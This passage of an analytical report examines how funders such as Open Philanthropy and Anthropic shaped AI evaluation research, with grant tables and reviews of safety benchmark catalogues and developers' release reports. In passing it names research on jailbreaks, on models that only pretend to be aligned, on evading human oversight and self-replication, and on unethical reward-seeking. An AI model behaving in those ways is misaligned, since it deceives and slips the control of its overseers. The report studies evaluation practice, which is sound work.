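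Open Philanthropy's companion call, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, paid out $2 million, 8 percent of what the benchmark call paid. It suggested polls of users, interviews with companies that deploy agents, collections of case studies and forecasts by experts. It also suggested randomised trials and gave two examples. In one, programmers with GitHub's coding assistant wrote a web server in about one hour instead of two. In the other, consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than a control group, and some tasks worse. Trials like the second come close to reliability evaluation, since they show which tasks people do worse with a model's help.

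None of the suggested projects concerned bias or privacy. The slides do not list fairness among the subjects out of scope for both calls, so a study of how deployed systems treat different groups may have been eligible for the companion call. But Open Philanthropy did not invite such a study in the text of that call, and it warned that it was more likely to reject proposals to the companion call than to the benchmark call.

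### The 2025 call

By February 2025 Open Philanthropy had concluded that its own benchmarks were becoming less useful. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that the company reported. Cybench tested for a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, but not for the ability to find the most valuable unknown software flaws.

The benchmark section of the new call, which Coefficient Giving still publishes, covered only catastrophic capabilities, unlike the 2023 call. Tasks had to measure abilities "directly relevant" to a global catastrophic risk, meaning one that could threaten billions of lives or do harm on a similar scale. Open Philanthropy's four priorities were AI research, rapid adaptation to unfamiliar and hostile environments, undermining human oversight, and cyberattacks. For anything else, including biology, applicants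 had to supply a threat model, a specific account of how the ability would lead to a catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy also preferred tests of dangerous skills to tests of the general skills behind them. Its example was testing hacking rather than ordinary programming. Several benchmarks it had funded a year earlier would have had trouble qualifying under that rule. The new call also required harder tasks, ideally ones that would take world-class experts days. One grant from this call went to Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, for a benchmark of a cyberattack from start to finish. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* lists the grant as $3.39 million over three years, more than any published grant from the 2023 call.

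The requirement of catastrophic relevance applied to only part of the call. Open Philanthropy had a separate track for the science of evaluation, where it would consider research on any capability as long as the findings could carry over to dangerous ones. The track's questions included how much prompt wording affects scores, how to put error bars on results, and how to tell whether test questions have leaked into training data. Researchers who work on everyday reliability also study these questions. A third track funded ways to let outsiders test models without compromising security.

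The stated purpose was governance. Some proposed rules take the form of "if-then commitments", in which a company agrees to pause training or tighten security if a model shows a certain ability. These rules work only if there is a trustworthy test of that ability. When a commenter on the announcement dismissed companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing", the Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the companies were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks should not decide these questions in the long term. In a 2026 call on biosecurity, the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still sought AI evaluations credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action if they trigger".

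### Anthropic and the AI Safety Fund

Anthropic announced a program to pay for outside evaluations in mid-2024. AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024) lists three areas of interest, starting with assessments of "AI Safety Levels", which determine what protections a model needs under Anthropic's safety framework once it acquires particular dangerous abilities. AINews' *Anthropic's New Initiative for Developing AI Model Evaluations* lists cybersecurity first in that area. The other two areas were what The Stack calls "advanced capability and safety metrics", and infrastructure for building tests.

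Anthropic's announcement listed societal impacts, including harmful bias, discrimination and over-reliance on AI, under metrics, along with advanced science, refusals and tests in more languages. A fairness researcher could therefore submit a proposal to Anthropic that Open Philanthropy's benchmark calls would have excluded. The order of the list still suggests the company's priorities, and the list doesn't show how much money each area received. In a later summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes the scheme simply as funding outside evaluations of "advanced AI capabilities".

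The AI Safety Fund's calls of late 2024 were narrower. The Frontier Model Forum lists one on biosecurity, one on cybersecurity, and one that combined the evaluation of agents with synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI. Synthetic content, which includes faked images and voices, was the closest the fund came to a social harm. In its *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, the fund asked for tests of whether language models could help someone misuse biology, for instance by pulling research together or troubleshooting experiments, and whether models contain information on how to get around the controls on dangerous pathogens. Some of these tests were to be uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without a model.

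### What the 2023 call paid for

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have published records of 22 grants connected with the 2023 call, worth $19.3 million. The table sorts them by what each project measures.

| Kind | Recipient | Subject of the benchmark or study | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: cyber | Stanford (Percy Liang) | Cyberattack | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
| Catastrophic: cyber | New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
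| Catastrophic: cyber | University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking | $800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Catastrophic: cyber | Straumli | Cyberattack | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Catastrophic: cyber | Daniel Kang, 2025 follow-on | Hacking | $265,000 | Good Ventures |
| Catastrophic: AI research | Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
| Catastrophic: AI research | Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Ideas for machine-learning projects | $880,000 | Open Philanthropy |
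| Catastrophic: AI research | Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| Catastrophic: AI research | Boston University | Academic machine-learning research | $756,396 | Good Ventures |
| Catastrophic: AI research | Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Catastrophic: AI research | ETH Zürich (Florian Tramèr) | Breaking published defences of AI models | $130,000 | Open Philanthropy |
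| Catastrophic: biology | FutureHouse | Biology research | $2,946,250 | Good Ventures |
| Catastrophic: autonomy | Harmony Intelligence | Making money unaided | $54,270 | Good Ventures |
| General work | Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Good Ventures |
| General work | Carnegie Mellon | Web tasks of engineers, managers and accountants | $547,452 | Good Ventures |
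| General work | Cambridge | Data science | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| General work | University of Minnesota | Legal tasks | $74,132 | Open Philanthropy |
| Other | Center for Open Science | Evaluating and replicating research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Other | Oxford | Replicating computational science | $622,167 | Good Ventures |
| Other | FutureSearch | Forecasting geopolitical events | $606,600 | Good Ventures |
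| Other | Metaculus | Forecasting against humans | $532,400 | Open Philanthropy |
| Other | Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

Under this classification, catastrophic capabilities received $13.6 million, or 70 percent of the money in the table. General work received 11 percent and everything else 18 percent. The table omits roughly $6 million of the call's $25 million, but even if all of that went to other subjects, catastrophic capabilities would still account for more than half of the total.

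Several of these labels are debatable. FutureHouse, which received the largest grant, is a nonprofit that wants to build AI scientists, and its benchmark, LAB-Bench, measures general skill in biology. The grant is in the catastrophic group because government institutes run LAB-Bench on new models. Reclassifying it lowers the catastrophic share from 70 to 55 percent. Reclassifying AI research as well, on the grounds that it endangers nobody directly, lowers the share to 34 percent, nearly all of it hacking. Critics of funding for bioweapons and cyber tests could use these grants to defend a figure of about a third or a half. The 70 percent figure depends on a wider definition that counts faster AI research as a route to catastrophe.

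The two Princeton grants are a good test of the sorting into catastrophic and general work. Narayanan's project counts as catastrophic because it measures AI research, although he is a critic of AI hype. Narasimhan's counts as general because it measures software engineering, although much of AI research is software engineering. Someone who read the benchmarks without the grant records might well swap the labels. The Narayanan grant fits the call's stated aim of finding tests that people with very different expectations would accept, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only believers in catastrophe could get the money.

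The "other" group would be hard to explain if the funder had cared only about mass harm. The largest project in that group is the Center for Open Science's. Wu (2024), a member of the team, writes in the post *Benchmark* that the researchers would test whether language models can determine if claims are true, which is useful to anyone worried about the quality of science.

Recipients also had some influence on the rules. Open Philanthropy thanked Liang, Hashimoto and Tramèr, among others, for comments on a draft of the call. All three later led projects in the table, worth $3.9 million in total. (Open Philanthropy's page does not link Hashimoto's grant to the call, but Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* does.) A funder in a small field will naturally consult the people best placed to apply, but this complicates the idea that money steered researchers,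 since some of them had helped decide what the money was for.

### Why one benchmark can serve two purposes

A benchmark of ordinary professional work can inform both forecasts of catastrophe and product choices. For example, a test might require an agent to find and fix a fault in a large program. A software company wants the score because it shows how much work the agent could take over. A forecaster wants it because an agent that can manage long engineering tasks is closer to automating AI research and to pursuing a harmful goal over many steps without help. Open Philanthropy's list of large-scale impacts included both the replacement of workers and mass destruction, and a single set of tasks can be relevant to both.

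The two users may want different numbers from the same benchmark, though. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for reliable upper bounds, estimates of the most that a model can do with good tools and plenty of attempts. If an agent completes a task 10 percent of the time, and testers allow ten independent tries and count any success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. That figure matters to a forecaster because an attacker can keep trying, but an accountant who wants the books done correctly the first time needs the 10 percent. The benchmark can supply both numbers only if its designers also report the single-attempt rate, which a funder looking for early warnings has less reason to insist on.

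So funding for general agent benchmarks partly supports reliability evaluation. It does little for social-impact evaluation, because an agent can have a high average success rate and still serve some groups of people badly.

### Whether the exclusions amount to a skew

Any specialised call excludes most subjects. The fairness programme that the National Science Foundation and Amazon set up in 2019 was not open to hacking benchmarks, but that does not prove it distorted research. The exclusions in the 2023 call matter to the wider claim only if researchers in the excluded fields lacked comparable funding elsewhere, which varied by field.

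Open Philanthropy's February 2025 call for technical safety research covered alignment and refusal well. Its many research areas included attacks that break a model's refusals and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, but not fairness.

Several funders supported work on reliability. Schmidt Sciences awarded $10 million in 2025, partly to reduce errors. Microsoft supports academic work on measuring models in general, including a project on whether language models share people's intuitions about mathematical functions. In 2026, Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, offered $3 million, according to Granted AI, for benchmarks of how agents use tools, recover from mistakes and complete long workflows. That offer came too late to affect research in 2023 to 2025, and Snorkel's business benefits from better tests.

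Research on AI's effects on society received some funding outside the companion call, but little of it was for testing. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Language Model Agents and Society* records a three-year grant of $999,986, beginning in November 2024, to a team led by Seth Lazar. Lazar had warned the year before about a narrow technical agenda. The project examines the social implications of language models from a "foundational perspective", so it is closer to philosophy than to building benchmarks.

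The critics' inference holds up best for fairness. Anthropic's scheme was open to fairness evaluations, but the 2019 programme had finished making awards, and the public-interest foundations earmarked no money for evaluation. None of the large private funders on either side of the dispute seems to have run a comparable call for fairness benchmarks. But this gap arose both because Open Philanthropy chose not to fund such tests and because foundations sympathetic to the subject chose to spend mostly on other things. The wording of the 2023 call can explain only Open Philanthropy's choice.

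The call's eligibility rules may have mattered more for researchers who could have worked on either subject. Liang's group at Stanford had earlier built HELM, a broad evaluation that scores language models on fairness, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy. Under the 2023 call, the group could get $2.9 million for a hacking benchmark but nothing for extending the fairness part of HELM to agents. The call therefore made the hacking benchmark easier to staff, though this does not show that the group gave up any fairness work.

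## Which kinds of benchmarks grew

Among published safety benchmarks, those testing how models handle harmful requests and attempts to trick them grew fastest after 2021. The share of bias tests fell from more than half to about a seventh, although researchers published more of them per year on average than before. Tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomy made up only a few percent. But these figures come from reviews whose selection rules exclude many of the tests that Open Philanthropy and other funders paid for.

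### A catalogue of 144 safety datasets

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest record of change over time. It reviews 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, all released between June 2018 and December 2024. The team started with 44 datasets they already knew, then found 51 more by posting the list on a website and asking people on Twitter and Reddit what was missing. They found the last 49 by following the references in each dataset's paper and in every new paper that turned up.

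They rejected an ordinary keyword search because it returns thousands of irrelevant papers and still misses bias tests that don't mention "safety". This was a good choice for the dispute over funding, because a search for "safety" would have undercounted the work that critics say lost out.

Röttger and colleagues included only text datasets that were free to download and dealt explicitly with safety. They defined safety broadly, to include bias, toxic content, harmful advice, moral values, power-seeking, flattery of users and attacks on a model's safeguards. They left out images and audio, tests of code-writing models and tests of general abilities such as reasoning. Some of the datasets are not benchmarks, since people also use them to train models, but 112 of the 144 are for evaluation only.

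Each dataset was assigned one main purpose. The largest group, with 53 datasets, was "broad safety", where each dataset covers several kinds of harm. Another 33 dealt with bias, and 25 with "narrow safety", meaning a single other problem, such as whether a model gives physically dangerous advice. Ethical and social values were the focus of 23. The remaining 10 were mostly chat-moderation data and prompts from public hacking competitions.

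| Year | All datasets | Bias datasets | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2021 | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 2022 | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| 2023 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| 2024 | 59 | 8 | 14% |

The totals in the table come from Röttger and colleagues. The bias column comes from sorting their full list by title and citation year, so the count for any single year may be off by one or two. The column's sums match their reported figures of 14 bias datasets through the end of 2021 and 33 overall.

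Up to 2021, 14 of 25 datasets tested for bias, or 56 percent. From 2022 to 2024, 19 of 119 did, or 16 percent. The share fell even though the number of new bias datasets rose from an average of 3.5 a year to 6.3, because other kinds grew much faster. Together they went from 11 datasets to 100, about a twelvefold increase in the yearly average.

However, the average does not show the peak in 2021, when researchers published nine bias datasets, more than in any year since. Output fell in 2022 and had nearly recovered by 2024. A critic could fairly describe this as stagnation in a booming field, while a defender could point to the rise in the average from 3.5 to 6.3 datasets a year.

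Nearly all of the fall in the bias share came between 2021 and 2023. Open Philanthropy launched its agent-benchmark call in November 2023, and the benchmarks it paid for began to appear in 2024, when the bias share stayed at 14 percent. The call therefore cannot explain the fall. Earlier grants from donors worried about extinction might have contributed, but Röttger and colleagues link the growth to other events. Interest in text-generating models rose after OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and concern about their safety rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. AI companies also started the move towards broad safety tests. In 2022 Anthropic released two large sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and Meta released two datasets on safe conversation.

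### Where the share went

The datasets that overtook bias datasets as the most common kind mostly test how a chatbot responds to harmful requests. Many of them test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Röttger and colleagues found 13 jailbreak datasets released from August 2023 onwards. Narrow tests, on subjects such as following rules and keeping personal information private, did not exist before 2022 but made up 15 of the 59 datasets in 2024.

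Several of these subjects also count as social-impact evaluation, including privacy and toxic content (which many of the broad datasets cover). A falling share for bias therefore overstates the decline of work on social harms as a whole.

Judging by title, only four of the 144 datasets deal mainly with catastrophic risk:

- WMDP (2024), which tests knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction
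- CyberattackAssistance (2023), which has 1,000 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks
- a set of questions on the risks of advanced AI, which Anthropic's researchers had a language model write (2023)
- MACHIAVELLI (2023), which tests whether a model behaves unethically to win rewards.

That is 3 percent of the whole list and 4 percent of the datasets released since 2023. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a broad dataset of several hundred harmful requests may include some about weapons. The figure also depends on how datasets are labeled. Röttger and colleagues cite HarmBench, a 2024 test of whether models refuse harmful requests, as an example of work on long-term risks in their introduction and as a broad safety benchmark later in the same paper.

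The tests people used changed more slowly than the tests researchers published. Röttger and colleagues looked at nine popular collections of benchmarks, which included 26 of the 144 datasets. The most widely used was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It appeared in four of the nine collections. BBQ, a bias test built in 2021, was one of five datasets that appeared in three. TrustLLM, the collection with the widest coverage of safety, had no test of chemical weapons knowledge, although EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness did. Someone who ran a standard collection in 2024 was therefore more likely to test a model for bias than for knowledge of weapons.

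### A second sample, sorted by type of harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, including some from 2025. It uses Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, so the sample includes benchmarks for face recognition, medical imaging and self-driving cars.

The researchers searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "fairness", "bias", "privacy" and "adversarial". They read and coded the papers in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, which happened after about 160 papers, and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to learn what problems benchmarks have, but a poor way to measure how common each type of benchmark is, because sampling stops when no new patterns appear, however many similar papers remain. The search terms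 also included no words for weapons, hacking or autonomy.

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by how well their designers understood the risk, using a grid named after Donald Rumsfeld, who popularised the phrase "unknown unknowns". They classed 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81 percent) as tests of "known knowns", predefined risks that designers test with prepared prompts or tasks. Another 33 looked for new forms of a risk that researchers already expected, such as by automatically generating new jailbreaks. Five tested for problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers tend to overlook, and two could reveal a danger that nobody had thought of.

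The 81 percent doesn't show that most testing concerns familiar present-day harms rather than speculative future ones. Yu and colleagues put WMDP and Cybench, the hacking benchmark from Stanford, among the known knowns along with BBQ, because the designers of all three decided beforehand what to look for. A field that tested only for bioweapons could have the same 81 percent. The finding is a criticism of how people on both sides of the funding dispute build tests.

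The coding tables don't record the type of harm, so these counts are rough and based on the titles in the list of benchmarks. About 65 of the 210 benchmarks (31 percent) test for bias or unfairness, 55 to 60 deal with harmful content, refusals and jailbreaks, and about seven deal with privacy. Only WMDP and Cybench test knowledge of weapons or the ability to attack computer systems. CVE-Bench, also on the list, sounds similar but measures whether an AI agent can repair known security flaws.

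A looser definition of catastrophic risk adds four more benchmarks. MACHIAVELLI and the questions that Anthropic's model wrote appear here as well. The other two test how much a model knows about itself and its situation, and how well methods catch models that only pretend to be aligned. That makes six, or 3 percent, close to the figure for Röttger and colleagues' list. The two samples overlap and neither was random, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Yu and colleagues warn that their counts show trends and are not exact, and their table lists one bias benchmark, UnQover, twice.

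The second sample has 12 bias benchmarks from 2021, 7 from 2022, 11 from 2023 and 18 from 2024. As in the first sample, the number dips after 2021, but here it recovers to well above the old peak. One reason is that Yu and colleagues included images. Five of the 2024 benchmarks missing from Röttger and colleagues' list test image systems, such as face recognition. Another five use text, including JobFair, on gender bias in hiring, and IndiBias, on social bias in India, and the earlier search seems to have missed them. The second sample has only eight bias benchmarks from 2025, but that fall may not be real, because Yu and colleagues stopped searching once they had seen enough.

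### Counting questions instead of benchmarks

Benchmarks vary widely in size, so another approach is to count the questions in them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this for six well-known benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, to see how well the questions cover the dangers listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code names 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, and 9 tendencies, such as discrimination and making things up.

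There were too many questions to label by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first had experts label a sample of 597 questions and measured how well the model agreed with them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, which is high for this kind of judgement.

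| What the question tests, according to the model | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | 54% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 29% | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 19% | 31.2% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 questions | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 questions | 0.004% |
| Evading oversight, self-replication, AI research | None | 0% |

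One question can fall under several headings, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent. The paper's best-known figures, 61.6 percent for hallucination and 31.2 percent for reliability, are averages that weight each benchmark equally. TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, therefore counts as much as MMLU, with 115,700 exam questions across 57 subjects. Equal weighting keeps MMLU, which has 59 percent of the questions, from dominating the results, but it makes each category's figure depend heavily on which benchmarks are included.

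Bias is the clearest example of how much a single benchmark can affect a category's average. More than 96 percent of the questions on bias come from BBQ, and 93 percent of BBQ's questions are about bias. Without BBQ, the average for bias would drop from 17.2 percent to about 2 percent, and a reader would conclude that AI testing had almost ignored discrimination.

Adding a hacking test has the reverse effect. Cybench has 40 tasks, all of which test hacking. If Prandi and colleagues had included it as a seventh benchmark, the average share for offensive hacking would have risen from 0.02 percent to (6 × 0.02 + 100) ÷ 7, or 14.3 percent, and bias would have fallen to 14.7 percent. As a share of all questions, hacking would have gone from 31 to 71 out of nearly 195,000, which is still below 0.04 percent. With the same 40 tasks added, hacking can therefore look about as well covered as bias or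 almost absent, depending on the method of counting.

Prandi and colleagues did not include Cybench or any other dedicated test of a catastrophic capability. They began with 23 benchmarks that five large developers had reported using. One was a biology test from the nonprofit SecureBio, listed as used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not among the final six. They removed coding and mathematics tests because these had little direct bearing on safety. This excluded SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix real software faults, a skill that matters for automated AI research. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult expert-written questions, although none of the five developers had reported using it.

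They acknowledge that companies also use specialised, often confidential testing by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but argue that this work is not part of the public evidence developers could use to show compliance with the law. The result is convincing on that narrower question, because the famous benchmarks of the time were exams, which don't test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The zeros result from how the benchmarks were selected, so they don't describe the whole field.

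Some of the labels are also doubtful. The model marked a question as testing hallucination if a wrong answer would be a false statement, so it gave that label to 88,648 of MMLU's exam questions. Prandi and colleagues note that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. The model also labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which seems implausible for an exam. The high agreement scores provide almost no evidence about the labels in rare categories. Only 17 of the 194,955 questions were about weapons, so the sample of 597 probably contained none of them.

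These figures do not show much reliability evaluation either. Most of the questions under hallucination and unreliability come from tests of knowledge or reasoning that were not designed to measure dependability in ordinary use. Prandi and colleagues point out that no benchmark in the set systematically checks whether a model gives the same answer from one day to the next or handles small changes in wording.

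### Catastrophic-capability tests and who paid for them

Tracing individual tests shows a different pattern from the three reviews. The table lists the main tests whose funder is on record, with one important exception, WMDP.

| Test | Date | What it measures | Who paid | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on advanced AI risk | 2023 | Attitudes that could make an AI system dangerous | Anthropic | Röttger and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |
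| CyberSecEval | December 2023 | Security of AI-written code; willingness to help with cyberattacks | Meta | Röttger and colleagues, in part |
| WMDP | 2024 | Knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction | Not among the published grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call | Röttger and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |
| Cybench | August 2024 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy's 2023 call | Yu and colleagues |
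| LAB-Bench | 2024 | Skills used in biology research | Open Philanthropy's 2023 call | None |
| Six projects on AI research | Grants from 2024 | Ability to do or speed up AI research | Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, $4.1 million | None |
| METR's tasks | 2023 onwards | What AI agents can do on their own | The Audacious Project, foundations and others | None |
| Cyberattack benchmark, University of California, Berkeley | Grant from 2025 call | A complete cyberattack | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, $3.39 million | None |
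| SecureBio's agent tasks | Grant of December 2025 | Tasks that would enable large-scale harm | AI Safety Fund | None |

Companies' own staff built the earliest tests in the table. Philanthropic grants became important in 2024. WMDP and Anthropic's questions, the tests that appear in both Röttger and colleagues' list and Yu and colleagues' sample, are not among the projects in the published records of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. Of the benchmarks that the call paid for, Cybench is the only one clearly present in any of the three reviews, so the reviews show little of what the call funded.

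The type of test explains much of this. WMDP is a fixed set of questions that a model answers once each, whereas the 2023 call funded tests in which an agent works through many steps. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks, or 68 percent, rely on single exchanges with a model. A count dominated by such benchmarks will leave out most of what a call for agent benchmarks produced.

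Some of this testing began before the grants. SWE-bench came out in October 2023, a month before the call opened. Open Philanthropy later funded this existing line of work by giving $1 million for a software-engineering benchmark to the Princeton group of Karthik Narasimhan, one of SWE-bench's developers. The hacking tests fit this pattern only partly. Meta published CyberSecEval in December 2023, before any grant from the call could have produced a benchmark, but Open Philanthropy then committed about $6.5 million to hacking tests across five grants. It seems unlikely that so many academic groups would have built hacking tests for agents that quickly without the money.

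Biology and autonomy benchmarks also depended on other funders. The published grants from the 2023 call include only one biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, and one small autonomy test. Most of the money for autonomy tests went through METR.

### What the reviews leave out

The reviews' rules exclude catastrophic-capability tests for different reasons. Röttger and colleagues left out tests of general ability, which would include LAB-Bench because it measures ordinary laboratory skills. They also left out tests of code-writing models, citing CyberSecEval as an example, but kept its 1,000 prompts about cyberattacks as a separate safety dataset. Yu and colleagues searched for words in titles and abstracts, and a paper on what agents can do in machine-learning research need not mention "fairness" or "safety".

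These rules also exclude reliability tests. Röttger and colleagues class sets of factual questions such as SimpleQA as tests of ability, and they included tests of factual accuracy only where these bore directly on safety. The three reviews therefore cannot show whether reliability evaluation grew or shrank between 2023 and 2025, although critics list it among the areas that lost out.

Private test sets are a larger gap, because Röttger and colleagues counted only datasets that anyone can download. They also looked at 29 releases of leading models up to July 2024 and found that 16 came with safety results. For 11 of those 16, the developer had used undisclosed data. Some of this private testing certainly concerned bias and harmful content, so not all of it would count as catastrophic-capability testing.

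Developers of dangerous-capability tests do have extra reasons for secrecy, however. A detailed set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone do it. Any public test can also end up in the data that companies use to train models, after which a high score may reflect memory. This problem affects every benchmark, but it is worse for a test that is supposed to trigger new safeguards, because a wrong result could lead to unnecessary safeguards or missing ones. Some tests in this area, such as uplift studies with human participants, are not datasets, so no catalogue of datasets would list them.

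By a rough calculation, the omissions could be enough to put catastrophic-capability benchmarks ahead of bias benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues' list has 59 datasets from 2024, of which 8 test for bias and only 1, WMDP, deals mainly with a catastrophic capability. The published records of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call include 13 grants for catastrophic capabilities, one of them a follow-on from 2025. If each of the other 12 had produced one benchmark by the end of 2024, which is a generous assumption, the list would have 71 entries, with 13 (18 percent) for catastrophic capabilities and 8 (11 percent) for bias.

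But the list also omits at least ten bias benchmarks from 2024 that Yu and colleagues found. Adding them would bring the total to 81 entries, of which 18 would test for bias (22 percent) and 13 for catastrophic capabilities (16 percent). Each correction reverses which category is larger. Assuming one finished benchmark per grant also overstates the catastrophic count, since the call allowed projects of up to two years. In every version of the count, catastrophic-capability testing was a small part of published work before 2023 and a noticeably larger one by the end of 2024, if the grants produced roughly what they promised.

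Counting benchmarks, even from a complete list, ignores large differences in their size and cost. Röttger and colleagues describe one bias dataset, HolisticBias, that combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. About half of the bias datasets on their list, 16 of 33, use templates in this way. Cybench's 40 tasks were funded by a $2.9 million grant. They would have cost about $73,000 each if the whole grant had gone into them, which it probably did not. Bias tests contain far more questions than hacking tests, but a handful of hacking tests may have cost more than several years of bias datasets, many of which had no dedicated grant that anyone has traced.

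No count yet covers 2026. Röttger and colleagues' analysis stops in December 2024, and the newest benchmarks sampled in Yu and colleagues' 2026 paper date from 2025. Tests funded by Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the second round of the AI Safety Fund would mostly have come out after those dates.

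## What AI developers test and report

The reports that AI developers publish with new models covered bias and environmental impact less in 2025 than in 2022. The companies' commercial interests explain that decline better than outside grants do. Those interests don't explain as well why some of the same companies publish many pages on weapons and hacking.

### Social impact in release reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored the reports that developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, and 248 post-release sources, mostly peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards by outsiders. It checked both for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label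 data and moderate content.

Sixteen volunteers scored each subject from 0 to 3. A report gets 0 for nothing specific on the subject, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a bare benchmark score, and 3 for a result with enough detail about the method to interpret it. When two volunteers scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85 percent of the time. The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how biased its models are or how carefully it tested them.

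Outsiders averaged 2.64 and developers 0.77. But Reuel and colleagues also give 0.77 as the average for academic developers' release reports alone. Companies and nonprofits both averaged 0.56 and government bodies 0.36, so the average for all release reports must be lower than 0.77. Weighting the quarterly scores by the number of models gives an average of 0.56. The overall developer figure probably also includes results that developers published later, such as fairness tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that came out a year and a half after the model. The averages for each subject are consistent with this, since they imply about 0.78 for all developers' entries.

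The study's design partly explains the gap between developers and outsiders. A developer that says nothing about privacy gets a 0, while an outsider who never studied privacy is missing from the data. The outside papers had also passed peer review, so they usually described their methods. The team's regression adjusts for year, country and type of organisation, but it uses the same zeros. Without the zeros, the average score for release reports rises from 0.56 to about 1.7. For bias it rises from 0.70 to about 2.1, so developers who discussed bias usually gave a result, but two-thirds of the reports had nothing specific on it.

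| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2023, second | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2023, fourth | 11 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 2024, first | 18 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 2024, second | 15 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
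| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 2024, fourth | 19 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2025, first | 14 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Weighted by the number of models, the bias score averaged 0.94 in 2022, 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first three quarters of 2025. Most of the fall came in the third quarter of 2024, when the score dropped from 0.87 to 0.23. A year later it rose to 1.09, the highest since early 2023, but that quarter had only 11 models. Four fully detailed reports and seven that didn't mention bias would produce the same average. The rise may be a recovery, or it may reflect which companies released models that summer. Without that quarter, the 2025 average would be 0.42.

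A changing mix of developers could also produce a decline in reporting, since newer companies tend to disclose little. Reuel and colleagues therefore compared each developer's reports over time. Meta published strong bias results with its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vague remarks with its most recent release. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

Reporting on the other subjects followed different trends. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.58 in 2023 and 0.23 in 2025. Reuel and colleagues date the decline to after the third quarter of 2023, but the quarterly scores had already fallen steeply by the start of that year. The average for unequal performance hardly changed, at 0.61 in 2023, 0.74 in 2024 and 0.68 in 2025. This category includes tests of how well a model works in different languages, which a company that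 sells its model abroad has good reason to publish.

Reuel and colleagues left out the reports that developers produce with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, because those deal with subjects such as biosecurity. Their study is good evidence that disclosure about bias declined, but because of this omission it can't show whether tests for catastrophic capabilities replaced bias tests in developers' reports.

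### What developers say about their motives

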